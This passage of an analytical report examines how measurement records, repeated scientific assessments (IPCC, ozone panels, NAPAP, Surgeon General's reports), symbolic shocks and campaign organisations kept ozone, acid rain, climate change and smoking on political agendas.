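All seven numbers come from problems that kept political attention, so this comparison cannot show that the four properties caused the attention to last. Showing that would take statistical tests that also cover problems that had good numbers but never won lasting attention.

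### Politics without the numbers, and numbers without the politics

Keeling's carbon dioxide record is the best evidence against giving measurements too much credit for political attention. The concentration rose for thirty years, from 313 ppm to about 350, before climate change became a major political issue in 1988. Some officials noticed earlier, and in 1965 a panel of presidential science advisers recommended measuring carbon dioxide for at least several more decades. But the curve looked much the same in 1988 as it had in 1987, so it cannot explain why attention jumped in 1988.

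At times the record depended on political attention more than it attracted it. According to the American Institute of Physics, funding for monitoring doubled twice between 1971 and 1975, after the environmental movement had made pollution a government responsibility. In 1981 the Reagan administration planned to end the Energy Department's support for carbon dioxide monitoring. Representative Al Gore held a hearing, the press covered it, and the embarrassed administration let the programme survive.

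Ozone is awkward for the opposite reason, because political action came before conclusive measurements. American consumers abandoned CFC spray cans in the late 1970s, before any regulation or measured loss of ozone. Governments signed the Vienna Convention, which promised cooperation on ozone, in March 1985, two months before the Halley paper appeared. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, recalled in a 2001 lecture that during the Montreal talks of 1986 and 1987 the models gave contradictory predictions each time scientists refined them. Measurements had not found the predicted loss over the middle latitudes, where most people in richer countries live. The Antarctic loss was public by then, but some scientists still attributed it to air movements or the solar cycle.

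Sources disagree about how much the Halley series contributed to the Montreal Protocol. UKRI says it led directly to the treaty, and cites a 2015 estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that without the series the treaty would have come five to ten years later. Bhartia and McPeters think it arguable that the discovery had no direct influence on the signing, but they are sure it helped the public and policymakers accept the phase-out. Deloitte's estimate looks much too high, because NASA had already submitted its own abstract in December 1984. Without the British paper, the news would probably have arrived a few months later.

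Grundmann argues that the nature of the problem better explains why the ozone agreement came so quickly. Five companies in four countries dominated CFC production, and cheap substitutes were becoming available. American producers, already under a domestic spray-can ban, wanted their European competitors to face the same rules. Fossil fuels, by contrast, are used throughout every country's economy, and that remains true after sixty-eight years of excellent carbon dioxide measurements.

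Measurements mattered more once the Montreal Protocol existed. According to Benedick, scientists established in March 1988 that CFCs were causing the Antarctic ozone loss, and governments then moved quickly to strengthen the controls. The list of restricted chemicals eventually grew from 8 to more than 90.

### What a number can do alone

Measurements have the most political effect when they can show whether someone has kept an existing promise. In 2018 researchers reported that CFC-11, a gas banned under the Montreal Protocol, was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than expected, which suggested that someone was still making it. Investigators traced the likely source to foam factories in China. The Chinese government acted, and by 2021 the gas was again declining as expected, according to the British Antarctic Survey. Without the treaty, the same readings would have interested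 scientists but had little political effect.

Without such a promise, measurements can still settle arguments about whether a harm is growing and give advocates reliable evidence when an opportunity comes, but they cannot create the opportunity. They also don't help if nobody reads them, as happened with the Halley sheets, and somebody has to fund them in the years when nobody cares.

Long-term measurement has been hard to fund. Keeling's programme cost barely $200,000 a year, yet the US National Science Foundation told him that it would not support "routine monitoring" indefinitely, because its job was to fund new discoveries. When Britain stopped funding its Antarctic ozone researchers in 1985, an American chemical industry association filled the gap. The association opposed controls but wanted the uncertainty resolved. In 2013 Keeling's son Ralph had to raise money from the public to pay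 salaries. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) warned that both American carbon dioxide programmes were at risk, and *Atmospheric carbon dioxide hits record 431 ppm* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reported that the Mauna Loa Observatory was still facing cuts a year later.

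## How did repeated scientific assessments keep issues alive?

Ministers can seldom judge what a run of ozone readings or death rates means, so they depend on scientific assessments. Most assessments contain no new research, but they can still bring a problem back to officials' attention. This is because a government or a treaty called for them, and because a body that reports every few years does so even when the problem is getting little attention. Each of the four older problems had at least one such body, but they worked under very different rules.

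### Four bodies and their rules

Health charities had been pressing President Kennedy for an inquiry into smoking, and in 1962 Luther Terry, the US Surgeon General (the federal government's chief public health spokesman), appointed ten outside scientists to review the evidence. Terry excluded anyone who had already taken a public position. He also let both the health organisations and the tobacco industry strike names off the list of candidates, which made it harder for the industry to call the committee biased later. The committee reviewed about 7,000 publications and concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. Much of the evidence was years old by the time Terry released the report in January 1964. He released it on a Saturday to spare the stock market and catch the Sunday papers.

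The 1965 law that put health warnings on cigarette packets also required yearly reports to Congress on smoking and health, which turned a single review into a series. More than thirty Surgeon General's reports on tobacco have followed, and the most important ones redefined the problem. The 1986 report concluded that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer in non-smokers, so smoking was no longer only a risk that smokers chose for themselves. The 1988 report concluded that nicotine is addictive, which made smoking look less like a free choice.

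The ozone panels have the firmest place in decision-making. Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol requires governments to review their controls at least every four years, and to convene expert panels beforehand to advise them. One panel covers the science, another the effects on health and the environment, and a third the technology and economics, including which uses of a chemical have workable substitutes. Birmpili (2018), in *Montreal Protocol at 30*, credits the panels with enabling governments to strengthen the treaty. She ran the treaty's secretariat at the time and had reason to praise it, but the timing is consistent with her claim. In 1991 the scientific panel reported spring and summer ozone losses over the middle latitudes, which measurements had failed to find during the Montreal talks. The next year governments brought forward the end of CFC production in richer countries from 2000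 to 1996, a change that cheaper substitutes also helped bring about.

Congress created the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) in 1980 and gave it ten years to establish the causes and effects of acid rain. Federal agencies ran it jointly. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) belongs to its member governments, which commission its reports and approve the summaries.

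| | Surgeon General's reports | Ozone panels | NAPAP, 1980–1990 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who commissions them? | The Surgeon General in 1962, Congress from 1965 | Governments, under the Montreal Protocol | Congress | Member governments |
| Who writes? | Outside scientists, later with staff of the federal smoking office | Hundreds of international experts | Agency scientists and researchers they funded | Scientists whom governments and other bodies nominate |
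| Who approves the text? | The committee in 1964, later the health department | The authors and the panel's co-chairs | A council of federal agencies | Governments, line by line for the summaries |
| How often? | Yearly by law at first, later irregularly | At least every four years | Interim report in 1987, final one at the end | Every five to eight years |
| Must a decision-maker respond? | No | Governments must review their controls | No | No |

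The last row matters most for keeping a problem on the governmental agenda. A health minister can ignore a Surgeon General's report, and Congress did not act on many of them. At the 2018 UN climate conference, four oil-producing countries, including the United States and Saudi Arabia, would not agree to "welcome" an IPCC report that the conference had requested. Parties to the Montreal Protocol can also reject their panels' advice, but they have to meet and discuss it.

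### One IPCC cycle, step by step

The IPCC's seventh assessment cycle, known as AR7, began in 2023. A cycle goes roughly as follows.

1. Governments elect a bureau of scientists to lead the work, decide which reports to produce and set a budget.
2. Experts meet to draft an outline of each report, which governments then approve. In February 2025 the IPCC agreed the outlines of its three main AR7 reports, on physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on mitigation, meaning ways to limit climate change.
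3. Governments, observer organisations and bureau members nominate authors, and the bureau chooses among them. It did so for AR7 in August 2025.
4. The authors assess the published research and write a first draft for outside experts to review. A second draft goes to experts and governments. The authors must consider every comment, and separate review editors check that they have. The 2021 report on physical science had 234 authors, who dealt with 78,007 comments.
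5. The authors condense the report into a summary for policymakers, and governments comment on it in writing.
6. Government delegates and authors meet, usually for a week or two, to approve the summary line by line.
7. A smaller team combines the three reports in a synthesis report, which goes through a similar approval. The IPCC expects to release the AR7 synthesis by late 2029.

At the approval meeting, a chair puts each sentence of the summary on a screen. Delegates propose changes, and the authors say whether the new wording still agrees with the underlying chapters. Small groups work on the disputed sentences, often late into the night. A sentence passes only when no government objects. Governments accept the long chapters as a whole, without negotiating their text.

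The authors can therefore veto a sentence that contradicts the evidence, but any determined government can also keep a true sentence out. The benefit is that every government present has approved the final text. In 2021, all of them, including Saudi Arabia and Russia, approved the statement that human influence has unequivocally warmed the planet. A minister from either country would find it awkward to dispute this later.

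### Credible, relevant and fair

Many assessments have little effect however good their science. To find out why, David Cash, Ronald Mitchell, William Clark and colleagues compared dozens of environmental assessments, and published their account in a 2003 article and a 2006 book, *Global Environmental Assessments*. They concluded that an assessment influences people who find it credible, relevant and fair (in their terms, credibility, salience and legitimacy). An assessment is credible if users believe the evidence and the experts, relevant if it answers a question users face in time for them to use the answer, and fair if the people running it have considered users' interests and given them a say.

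Each audience judges a report for itself, so the same report can convince American officials but not Indian ones. Few people from developing countries helped write the first IPCC assessment, and some of those countries' governments suspected that it served the interests of the rich. Each IPCC working group now has a co-chair from a developing country.

The three qualities can also conflict. Keeping officials away from the authors may make a report more credible, but the authors are then more likely to answer questions that no official asked. When governments approve the summary line by line, they see it as fairer, but some scientists trust it less. Cash and colleagues therefore treated an assessment as a long conversation between experts and users, with the printed report as only one part. A weakness of this account is that researchers usually judge the three qualities after they know whether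 an assessment succeeded, and it is easy to find a lack of relevance in one that failed.

### Did half a billion dollars on acid rain buy any influence?

NAPAP is a hard test because it had money, ten years and some excellent scientists. Its research cost $537 million, according to the Bangor Daily News' *10-year study says acid rain a problem, but not a disaster*, and filled 27 technical reports. NAPAP's *1990 Integrated Assessment report* drew on these to compare the cost and effectiveness of ways to cut emissions, which was what Congress most needed.

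The finished assessment appeared in 1991, too late to influence the Clean Air Act amendments, which President George H. W. Bush signed in November 1990. Bush had sent Congress his proposal for a ten-million-ton cut in sulphur dioxide in mid-1989, and that figure had been in bills before Congress since the early 1980s. Political events ended the deadlock. Bush had promised action during his 1988 campaign, and in 1989 George Mitchell of Maine, who supported controls, replaced Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, as Senate majority leader.

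The delays had several causes. GAO's *Improved Atmospheric Model Should Help Focus Acid Rain Debate* (1989), a report by Congress's auditors, found that NAPAP had finished its main computer model two years behind schedule. The late model had not held up the final assessment, because other parts were also unfinished. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Energy Department were also arguing about how widely power companies would adopt cleaner coal technology. Both agencies sat on the council in charge, so neither could overrule the other.

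Trust was a further problem. NAPAP's 1987 interim report counted a lake as acidic only if its pH was about 5 or lower, although some fish and many smaller animals suffer at a pH well above that. Critics said the summary played down the damage, and Canada's environment minister called it "voodoo science". The programme's director, J. Laurence Kulp, left soon afterwards. In *Acid Rain*, a magazine article from early 1990, Kulp noted that scientists had at first suspected harm to crops, forests, buildings and human health as well as to lakes and streams. Research during the 1980s found much less damage to crops and most forests than they had feared.

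When NAPAP's final draft did appear, its scientists described acid rain as a long-term problem that needed controls but was less of a crisis than some had suggested. Supporters and opponents of deep cuts both welcomed it, according to the Bangor Daily News. Because both sides could quote it, the draft was unlikely to change many votes.

In Cash and colleagues' terms, NAPAP's technical work was mostly credible, its synthesis came too late to be relevant, and environmentalists and Canadians doubted its fairness. Their account fits the case, but Congress was still able to pass a strong law without waiting for the official assessment. For most of the 1980s the programme may even have delayed controls, because the Reagan administration, which opposed them, could answer every demand by saying that the research was still under way. NAPAP helped keep acid rain on the governmental agenda, but it also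 gave officials a respectable reason not to put it on the decision agenda.

The case that NAPAP influenced the 1990 law is stronger than the date of its final report suggests. NAPAP (2010) describes research by the programme and others during the 1980s as having "culminated" in the law's acid rain provisions. This is the programme's claim about itself, but there is evidence for it in the law. Legislators needed to know how much each power station had been emitting before they could share out sulphur permits, and the act refers to NAPAP's inventory of 1985 emissions for this purpose. Congressional staff also heard about results years before the final report came out.

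Critics estimated that the controls would cost up to $5 billion a year, about a hundred times NAPAP's annual spending, which makes the programme's own cost look more reasonable. Congress evidently thought the programme worth keeping, since the same 1990 law renewed it. According to NAPAP's *National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program Report to Congress*, legislators now wanted periodic reports on the costs, benefits and effectiveness of the new controls. This task was easier than the first because NAPAP had a policy to check and no single deadline to miss.

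### Slowness, caution and political editing

Critics make similar complaints about most assessments, and the IPCC attracts the most. The first is that it is slow. By the time a main report appears, its newest sources are often more than a year old, and the next report is about six years away. In January 2024 governments discussed replacing the large assessment with a series of shorter reports on specific topics, but they kept the usual format, according to Carbon Brief's article on the meeting, *IPCC*. The IPCC already publishes some special reports between the large ones. Six years is probably tolerable for keeping attention on a problem that changes over decades. The delay is more serious for policy because legislators do not wait for an assessment to be finished, as NAPAP found.

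Experts who must agree on a text also tend to be cautious. The 1964 committee called smoking a habit, and no Surgeon General called it an addiction until 1988. In 2007 the IPCC left rapid changes in ice-sheet flow out of its sea-level projections because it did not think it could estimate them. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists lean towards underestimates out of a professional dislike of drama.

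The usual reply is that exaggeration does more harm than caution. The same 2007 assessment contained an unfounded statement that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. When the mistake became widely known in early 2010, it brought the IPCC weeks of hostile coverage and an outside review of its procedures. Repeated assessments, unlike a single report, also let cautious authors correct themselves. The next IPCC report, in 2013, included an estimate for ice flow and raised the sea-level projections.

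Political editing is the most damaging of the three charges. In Berlin in 2014, governments removed charts of emissions by countries' income group from an IPCC Summary for Policymakers, because some feared the charts would be used against them in treaty negotiations. Robert Stavins, a lead author, complained that the document had become a summary *by* policymakers. The charts stayed in the full report, as defenders point out, but far fewer people read it. A stronger defence is that the editing took place in front of the authors, who could protest and did. Officials can shape a text without any such meeting, as critics accused NAPAP's leadership of doing in 1987.

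The rules themselves can be revised, but slowly. Governments are supposed to review the IPCC's principles and procedures every five years, but at their March 2026 meeting they postponed the review to later sessions, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *IPCC wraps up 64th plenary session in Bangkok* (2026).

### The ozone panels in 2026

The ozone panels are still on schedule. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) counts the 2022 scientific assessment as the tenth. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) reports that the final author meeting for the next one took place in Geneva in July 2026. The executive summary is out, and the full report is due at the end of the year.

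The panels still have plenty to report, even though governments have phased out over 99 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. The 2022 assessment found unexpectedly large emissions of chemicals that the treaty permits as raw materials for making other products, known as feedstocks. Newer research suggests that rising feedstock emissions and space debris could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

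At their meeting in November 2026, governments considered the panels' update on HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that escapes during the manufacture of a refrigerant. The atmosphere contains more of it than countries' reported emissions can explain. According to the Ozone Secretariat, governments encouraged one another to share data voluntarily and asked the scientific panel for more analysis. The decision was weak, but it puts the discrepancy on the agenda of a later meeting. Governments also cut costs, and two of the technology panel's committees, on foams and on the pesticide methyl bromide, will normally report only every two years.

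### The IPCC's missing timetable

The IPCC is in much worse shape. Its authors have been drafting the AR7 reports without knowing when they are due, because governments have not agreed on a timetable since talks on it stalled in 2024. Setting one used to be a formality. Many richer countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports finished in time for the next global stocktake, a review of progress under the Paris Agreement that concludes at a UN climate conference in late 2028. Basu (2026), in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, names Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya among those resisting. They say a longer schedule would protect scientific rigour and allow more countries to take part.

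The dispute fits Cash and colleagues' framework, with one side asking for relevance and the other for credibility and fairness. Each can accuse the other of using science for political ends. The side that wants a slower schedule includes major oil exporters, which have an obvious interest in a stocktake with less science in it. But India and Kenya reasonably object that reviewing thousands of pages is a burden on governments with few experts.

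The IPCC's October 2026 meeting in Addis Ababa was the sixth in a row to end without a timetable, and it left the panel without a budget for the following year, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). The United States, long a major funder, had announced in January that it was withdrawing from the panel. Governments met online and agreed a 2027 budget on 4 December, but put off the timetable until a March meeting in Singapore, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the physical science group, said work could continue "under very difficult conditions".

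The delay probably means that the three reports will not all be ready in time for the stocktake. Jim Skea, who chairs the IPCC, had warned that it could publish all three by the end of 2028 only if governments chose a timetable before the end of 2026. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four timetables considered in Addis Ababa. Even under the fastest, only the physical science report would appear before the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028.

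### Cuts to the US smoking office

The Surgeon General's reports depended on a small staff at the Office on Smoking and Health, part of the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In April 2025 the Trump administration eliminated nearly all of the office's posts, according to the American Lung Association's *Federal Highlights*. The office had supported the National Youth Tobacco Survey and regular CDC articles on tobacco use as well as the reports, according to a letter from ACS CAN (2026), the campaigning arm of the American Cancer Society. The last Surgeon General's report on tobacco before the cuts came out in November 2024.

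The surveys have been disrupted less than the analysis of their data. Data collection for the 2025 youth survey ended early, according to the American Lung Association's *New Report Details Devastating Impact of Federal Cuts on Lifesaving Tobacco Prevention*. The *November Update* (2025) from NAQC, an association of telephone services for people quitting smoking, reported a plan for the Food and Drug Administration to continue the survey. Federal surveys of adults also continued. But when adult smoking fell below 10 per cent for the first time, in 2024, no federal agency announced it. The public learned of the 9.9 per cent figure over a year later from Israel Agaku, an outside researcher who had analysed the government's data, according to STAT News' *Smoking rates are at a historic low* (2026).

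Federal reporting has not stopped completely. In May 2026 the CDC published a smoking rate of 9 per cent for 2025, according to Ms. Magazine's *Making Americans Smokers Again* (2026). But a Surgeon General's report takes far more work than a single percentage, because experts must spend years drafting and reviewing it. Outside researchers can do some of the analysis, but their work lacks the official standing that made the 1964 report news. Congress voted to restore the tobacco control office's funding for 2026, but *The major consequences of abolishing the Office of Tobacco Control*, by the French anti-smoking group Génération Sans Tabac, describes that funding as fragile.

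## What did shocks and symbols add?

Scientists had published warnings about acid rain, ozone loss and carbon dioxide for years before the 1980s, when public alarm about each rose sharply within months. A magazine cover, a satellite picture and a Senate hearing were the immediate triggers, though they added little to what specialists already knew.

Kingdon counted powerful symbols as focusing events, along with disasters. Birkland (2018) argues that this was too broad and prefers to limit the term to sudden events. Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. An event gives better arguments to people who already want a change. Congress had argued for over a decade about who should pay for oil spills when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in 1989, and it passed a law the next year. Hurricanes often did more damage but led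 to less new policy, partly because few organised groups were pressing for better preparation.

A slow-moving problem seldom produces such an event. The ozone loss was already several years old when scientists discovered the hole, Germany's forests were declining gradually, and the Senate hearing and the school strikes of 2019 were planned. In each case, people made a gradual process look like something happening now.

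### The ozone hole

The British scientists at Halley Bay tried to make their 1985 graph easy to read. Grevsmühl (2017), in *A visual history of the ozone hole*, found that the published version squeezed the years onto a narrower axis than an early draft had, so that the fall in ozone looked steeper. Joseph Farman, the lead author, thought anyone could see the point. Few news outlets took notice, perhaps because the graph covered a single Antarctic station.

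NASA's satellite team combined about 140,000 readings a day into a map of the southern hemisphere. Contour lines joined places with equal ozone, and bright false colours marked the low values, so the thin region looked like an object with an edge. Sherwood Rowland, who had helped raise the alarm about CFCs in 1974, had begun calling it a "hole", according to RealClimate (2017). The word is a metaphor, since no part of the ozone layer is empty of ozone. Bhartia and McPeters recount that Rowland borrowed the map at a scientific meeting in August 1985 and gave it to the *New York Times*, which printed it that November.

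Governments signed the Montreal Protocol less than two years later. Twenty-five years after that, Pawan Bhartia, who had presented the first map, told NASA writer Kathryn Hansen that the discovery led to the treaty and that policymakers needed little persuading once they had seen the map. His 2018 paper with McPeters is more doubtful about the map's influence. That view fits the dates better, since the Vienna Convention came before the map.

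The picture probably did more to keep ozone in the news afterwards. The hole reopens every southern spring, and NASA's *World of Change* has an image for every year but one from 1979 to 2026. Journalists therefore get a new picture each year, even without another disaster.

The sociologist Sheldon Ungar's *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000) gives two reasons why people understood the ozone hole so much better than climate change. The first is that ozone had "bridging metaphors", familiar images from popular culture that help people grasp unfamiliar science. The ozone layer was described as a shield with a hole in it, and people who had seen spaceships lose their shields in films could understand the danger. Climate change had only the greenhouse, which most people think of as a pleasant place. The second reason is that ozone loss became what Ungar calls a "hot crisis", a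 danger that feels immediate and matters in everyday life. People could connect it with sunburn and skin cancer.

Ungar's argument is persuasive about understanding but weaker about politics, because he compared two problems whose outcomes he already knew and whose remedies differed in cost.

A vivid image can also mislead. Grevsmühl points out that NASA's maps showed neither the pollutants nor the countries that released them. Many people later took the hole to be the cause of climate change, imagining that it let in extra sunlight which heated the planet, according to Mètode's *Is there a hole in the ozone layer of your climate change?*

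### Dying forests in West Germany

*Waldsterben* is German for forest death. In the 1970s West German foresters noticed that silver firs were losing their needles. Bernhard Ulrich, a soil scientist in Göttingen, had been measuring what fell on a research forest since the 1960s. He concluded that acid was washing nutrients out of the soil and releasing aluminium, which damages roots. In 1981 he warned that large forests would start to die within about five years. That November the news magazine *Der Spiegel* put the dying forest on its cover. Most readers had walked in a forest, so they could picture the loss even though few knew any soil chemistry.

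Official surveys added to the alarm. They classed 8 per cent of the forest area as damaged in 1982, 34 per cent in 1983 and about half in 1984. Much of the increase came from a change in method. The first survey relied on reports from forest offices, while the later ones inspected tree crowns systematically and counted even slight needle loss as damage.

The government acted quickly. West Germany had resisted Scandinavian demands for sulphur cuts, but it changed sides at an international conference in June 1982. Officials had been working on strict limits for large power stations since the 1970s, and the government imposed them a year later, just after the Green party had entered the federal parliament for the first time. Sulphur dioxide emissions from the country's power stations fell by more than 80 per cent by the end of the decade, and West Germany pressed the rest of the European Community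 to adopt similar rules.

The most intense alarm lasted about five years, until the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986 displaced it. A yearly forest survey continued and brought the subject back into the newspapers for a few days at a time.

The forests did not die on the scale Ulrich had forecast. Spruce forests near the Czech border suffered badly, but most German forests kept growing. The forecast was too pessimistic, though its defenders credit the sulphur cuts with saving the forests. The cuts did protect soils and lakes, but the five years in Ulrich's forecast ended in 1986, before many power stations had installed the equipment to meet the new limits.

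Opponents of environmental rules have cited *Waldsterben* as an example of hysteria ever since, but the wider damage to credibility seems to have been small. *Der Spiegel* put the ozone hole on its cover in August 1987, as Grevsmühl notes, and the German parliament set up an inquiry into threats to the atmosphere the same year. In 1990 the government adopted one of the most ambitious climate targets in the world. This evidence is indirect, and much of it dates from before most people realised that the forecast had failed. That delay probably helped the advocates. The forests' survival was not news on any particular day, and the power stations were already cleaner by the time experts had abandoned the forecast. Newspapers revived the term *Waldsterben* when drought and bark beetles killed large areas of German spruce after 2018.

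### James Hansen's testimony

On 23 June 1988 James Hansen, who directed a NASA climate institute, told a US Senate committee that he was 99 per cent certain the world's warming was not a natural fluctuation. The temperature in Washington was about 37°C and much of the country was in drought. Senator Timothy Wirth had deliberately scheduled the hearing for the summer. The *New York Times* put the story on its front page.

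Hansen had told senators much the same thing in November 1987, and the press had largely ignored him. The scientific case changed little in seven months, so the weather and Hansen's blunter language probably made the difference. Ungar (1992), in *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem*, similarly argued that scientists' claims failed to attract much public attention until the 1988 drought caused a scare. In his account, environmental claims do best when they "piggyback" on a dramatic event, and people become less receptive as their concern about the event fades.

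American press interest faded after 1989. Britain had a similar wave of interest, though the drought was in America. *The Changing Prioritization of Environmental Protection in Britain* (Kenny 2022) reports that British news articles mentioning the greenhouse effect or global warming rose from 30 in 1987 to 275 in 1988 and 1,538 in 1989. Margaret Thatcher, then prime minister, warned about the climate in a speech in September 1988. Press attention to global environmental issues fell sharply in 1991. The drought may explain when American interest began, but British interest needs other explanations, including Thatcher taking up the subject.

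Hansen's testimony gave existing work on climate change a much larger audience, but it is hard to credit with any particular decision. Wirth's own bill to cut carbon dioxide emissions failed. The IPCC held its first meeting that November, but UN bodies had started planning it in 1987. A climate conference in Toronto called for a 20 per cent cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. It opened four days after Hansen spoke, but it had been scheduled months earlier.

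### The protests of 2019

Greta Thunberg, a 15-year-old Swede, began her school strike alone outside the Swedish parliament in August 2018. In March 2019 more than a million pupils around the world went on strike on a single day. An IPCC report in October 2018 had given them a target, to keep warming to 1.5 degrees, and a sense of how little time was left. In April 2019 the British group Extinction Rebellion blocked major roads in London.

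Britain provides the best evidence on whether such protests changed public opinion. Kirby (2023), in *Modelling the fall and rise in the importance of the environment*, examined monthly figures from 2006 to 2019 on how many people named the environment among the country's most important issues. Protest and concern can each cause the other, so Kirby jointly estimated several equations in which protest, public concern, news coverage and parliamentary debate could influence one another.

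Concern predicted protest, but a surge in protest also predicted higher concern in the following months. The size of recent protests mattered, but the number of arrests, Kirby's measure of disruption, did not seem to. Natural disasters and UN climate conferences had no consistent effect. Most of the link between protest and later concern came from the last part of the period, so the study is largely a test of one wave of protest in one country. A poll analysis reproduced by climatechange.ie found that British concern about climate change had already reached a record in March 2019, after the first school strikes but before the London blockades.

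News coverage did not drive concern in Kirby's monthly figures. *Mass Media Influence on the Rapid Rise of Climate Change* (2022) found an effect, but mainly among people who already cared about the climate. It used daily data from 6,905 online articles and surveys of 25,445 people. The two results are compatible if the effect of a news story wears off within days.

Parliament declared a climate emergency in May 2019, and in June the government made net-zero emissions by 2050 a legal target. Ministers had asked their official advisers about such a target in October 2018, before school strikes spread across Britain, so the protests helped a proposal that was nearly ready. Kirby also found that concern tended to fall when Parliament debated climate change more, though this pattern mostly reflects what happened after the June law. Some people may have felt that the government was now dealing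 with the problem.

The decline did not last. About 25 per cent of the public named the environment as a top issue shortly after the December 2019 election, according to Kirby, and 40 per cent in November 2021, when Britain hosted the UN climate conference. In 2012 the figure had been below 5 per cent, The Independent reports. By the 2021 conference the pandemic had largely stopped the strikes, so other things must have sustained the later concern.

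A study of US environmental legislation by Jon Agnone found that each additional protest covered in the *New York Times* raised the likelihood of legislation passing by 1.2 per cent, according to Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026). Protest and public opinion had more influence together than either had alone. The Fund pays for climate protests, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

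### Media storms and congressional hearings

Politicians may react more to a sudden burst of news than to the same number of stories spread over a year. Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues (2017) tested this in *The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention*, using 31,034 front-page stories in the *New York Times* and 15,435 congressional hearings from 1996 to 2006. They sorted both into 16 domestic topics and compared each topic's monthly share of hearings with its average share of the front page over the previous three months.

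They defined a media storm as coverage of a subject that rises by at least 150 per cent in a week, fills at least a fifth of the front page, and lasts at least a week. There were 61 domestic storms in the period. One extra percentage point of front-page coverage raised a topic's share of hearings by:

0.26 + 0.13 × s percentage points

Here s is the number of the previous three months with a storm on the topic. Compared with none, one stormy month therefore raises the effect of each extra point of coverage by 50%, and two double it.

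The result is less encouraging for slow-moving problems than it looks. The full equation also subtracts 2.4 points for each stormy month, so a storm is associated with more hearings than the same amount of calmer coverage only when the topic averages more than about 18 per cent of the front page over three months. Climate change, at under 2 per cent of articles in leading American newspapers in the late 2000s, was far below that, though the measures differ. Walgrave and colleagues' examples of storms include Hurricane Katrina and the Columbine school shooting, which would have led to some hearings even with modest coverage. The study also covers only the following few months, so it cannot show whether Congress stayed interested.

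### Starting attention or renewing it

Online attention to climate change also comes in bursts, and mostly different people take part each time. Meyer, Peach and colleagues (2023), in *Between Calls for Action and Narratives of Denial*, studied the five busiest moments for climate change on Twitter each year from 2017 to 2021. Of the 896,600 users who posted during these peaks, only 17.9 per cent did so in more than one. Several peaks followed speeches by Thunberg, including one at a UN climate conference, a scheduled meeting that gave her an audience. Protests and conferences also drew many posts denying climate change or attacking the protesters.

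If most of the audience loses interest after each burst, somebody else has to keep working on the problem in between. Researchers had done so for years in all four cases, and in at least three, officials also had a relevant proposal or negotiation under way. This suggests symbols mostly amplify attention that already exists among specialists. But all four symbols are famous because they succeeded, and many forgotten ones may have had equally good preparation behind them.

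*Waldsterben* comes closest to a symbol that prompted government action. Ulrich had data from his own research site, but West Germany had no national survey of forest damage when *Der Spiegel* ran its cover. The government began one because of the alarm, and officials still inspect the trees every summer.

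## What did permanent campaign organisations do, and what did their opponents do?

A shock gives campaigners an audience for a few months, but changing a law usually takes years. Organisations with paid staff can use the time between shocks to sue regulators, check whether officials enforce existing rules, draft model laws and brief journalists. Each of the four older problems had organisations like this on both sides, and on tobacco the industry organised first.

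### The tobacco industry's research committee

In December 1953 the heads of the main American cigarette companies met in New York. Newspapers had been reporting studies that linked smoking to cancer, and sales were falling. The public relations firm Hill & Knowlton advised them to sponsor their own research, because attacking the scientists would look bad. In January 1954 the companies announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in full-page advertisements in more than 400 newspapers, and promised to help find out whether smoking was harmful.

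The committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, gave scientists about $282 million over four decades. Much of the research was respectable, but a lot of it dealt with the general biology of cancer rather than whether cigarettes caused it. The committee's spokesmen told reporters that the question was unsettled and needed more study, which gave them an opposing view to include in their stories. An executive at one cigarette company wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product".

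A separate body, the Tobacco Institute, lobbied for the industry from 1958. The industry often benefited even from laws it had resisted. *Compromise or Capitulation?* describes how the 1965 act that put warnings on cigarette packets also stopped states and cities from regulating cigarette advertising. The warnings then helped the companies in court, where they could argue that smokers had known the risk.

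### Action on Smoking and Health

In 1966 a New York television station refused free airtime to John Banzhaf, a lawyer who wanted to reply to its cigarette advertisements. He complained to the Federal Communications Commission, which required broadcasters to air both sides of controversial issues. The commission agreed with him in June 1967, and stations began showing roughly one anti-smoking message for every three cigarette advertisements.

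Banzhaf then left his law firm, which had Philip Morris as a client, and founded Action on Smoking and Health (ASH) to defend the ruling. According to Time's *Cigarettes and Society*, ASH monitored stations to make sure they ran the messages. Banzhaf expected to need about $25,000 to fight the industry's appeal to the Supreme Court. Time valued the free airtime at $75 million a year. The Cato Institute's lower figure of $50 million is still 2,000 times the expected legal cost.

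The messages seem to have worked. The National Cancer Institute's *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Influence Tobacco Control Media Interventions* (2020) includes an estimate that they cut consumption by 531 cigarettes per person a year, while cigarette advertising added only 95. The size of the effect is uncertain because the messages began soon after the first Surgeon General's report, but *Studying the Effects of Alcohol Advertising on Consumption* reports that several studies agree that the messages reduced consumption.

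Congress then banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from January 1971. Health officials welcomed the ban, but it also ended the stations' duty to show the replies. The companies moved their money to billboards and sports sponsorship, health groups could not afford to match them, and cigarette consumption began to rise again. No sustained national anti-smoking advertising ran for the next thirty years.

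### Local campaigns and the industry's answer

Clara Gouin started the first grassroots non-smokers' rights organisation, Group Against Smoking Pollution, in 1970, according to Marketplace (2019). Californian groups with the same name merged in 1976, then lost two ballot campaigns for statewide limits on indoor smoking. The tobacco industry spent more than $10 million against them, according to Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights' own timeline, *Pivotal Events in Smokefree Movement History*.

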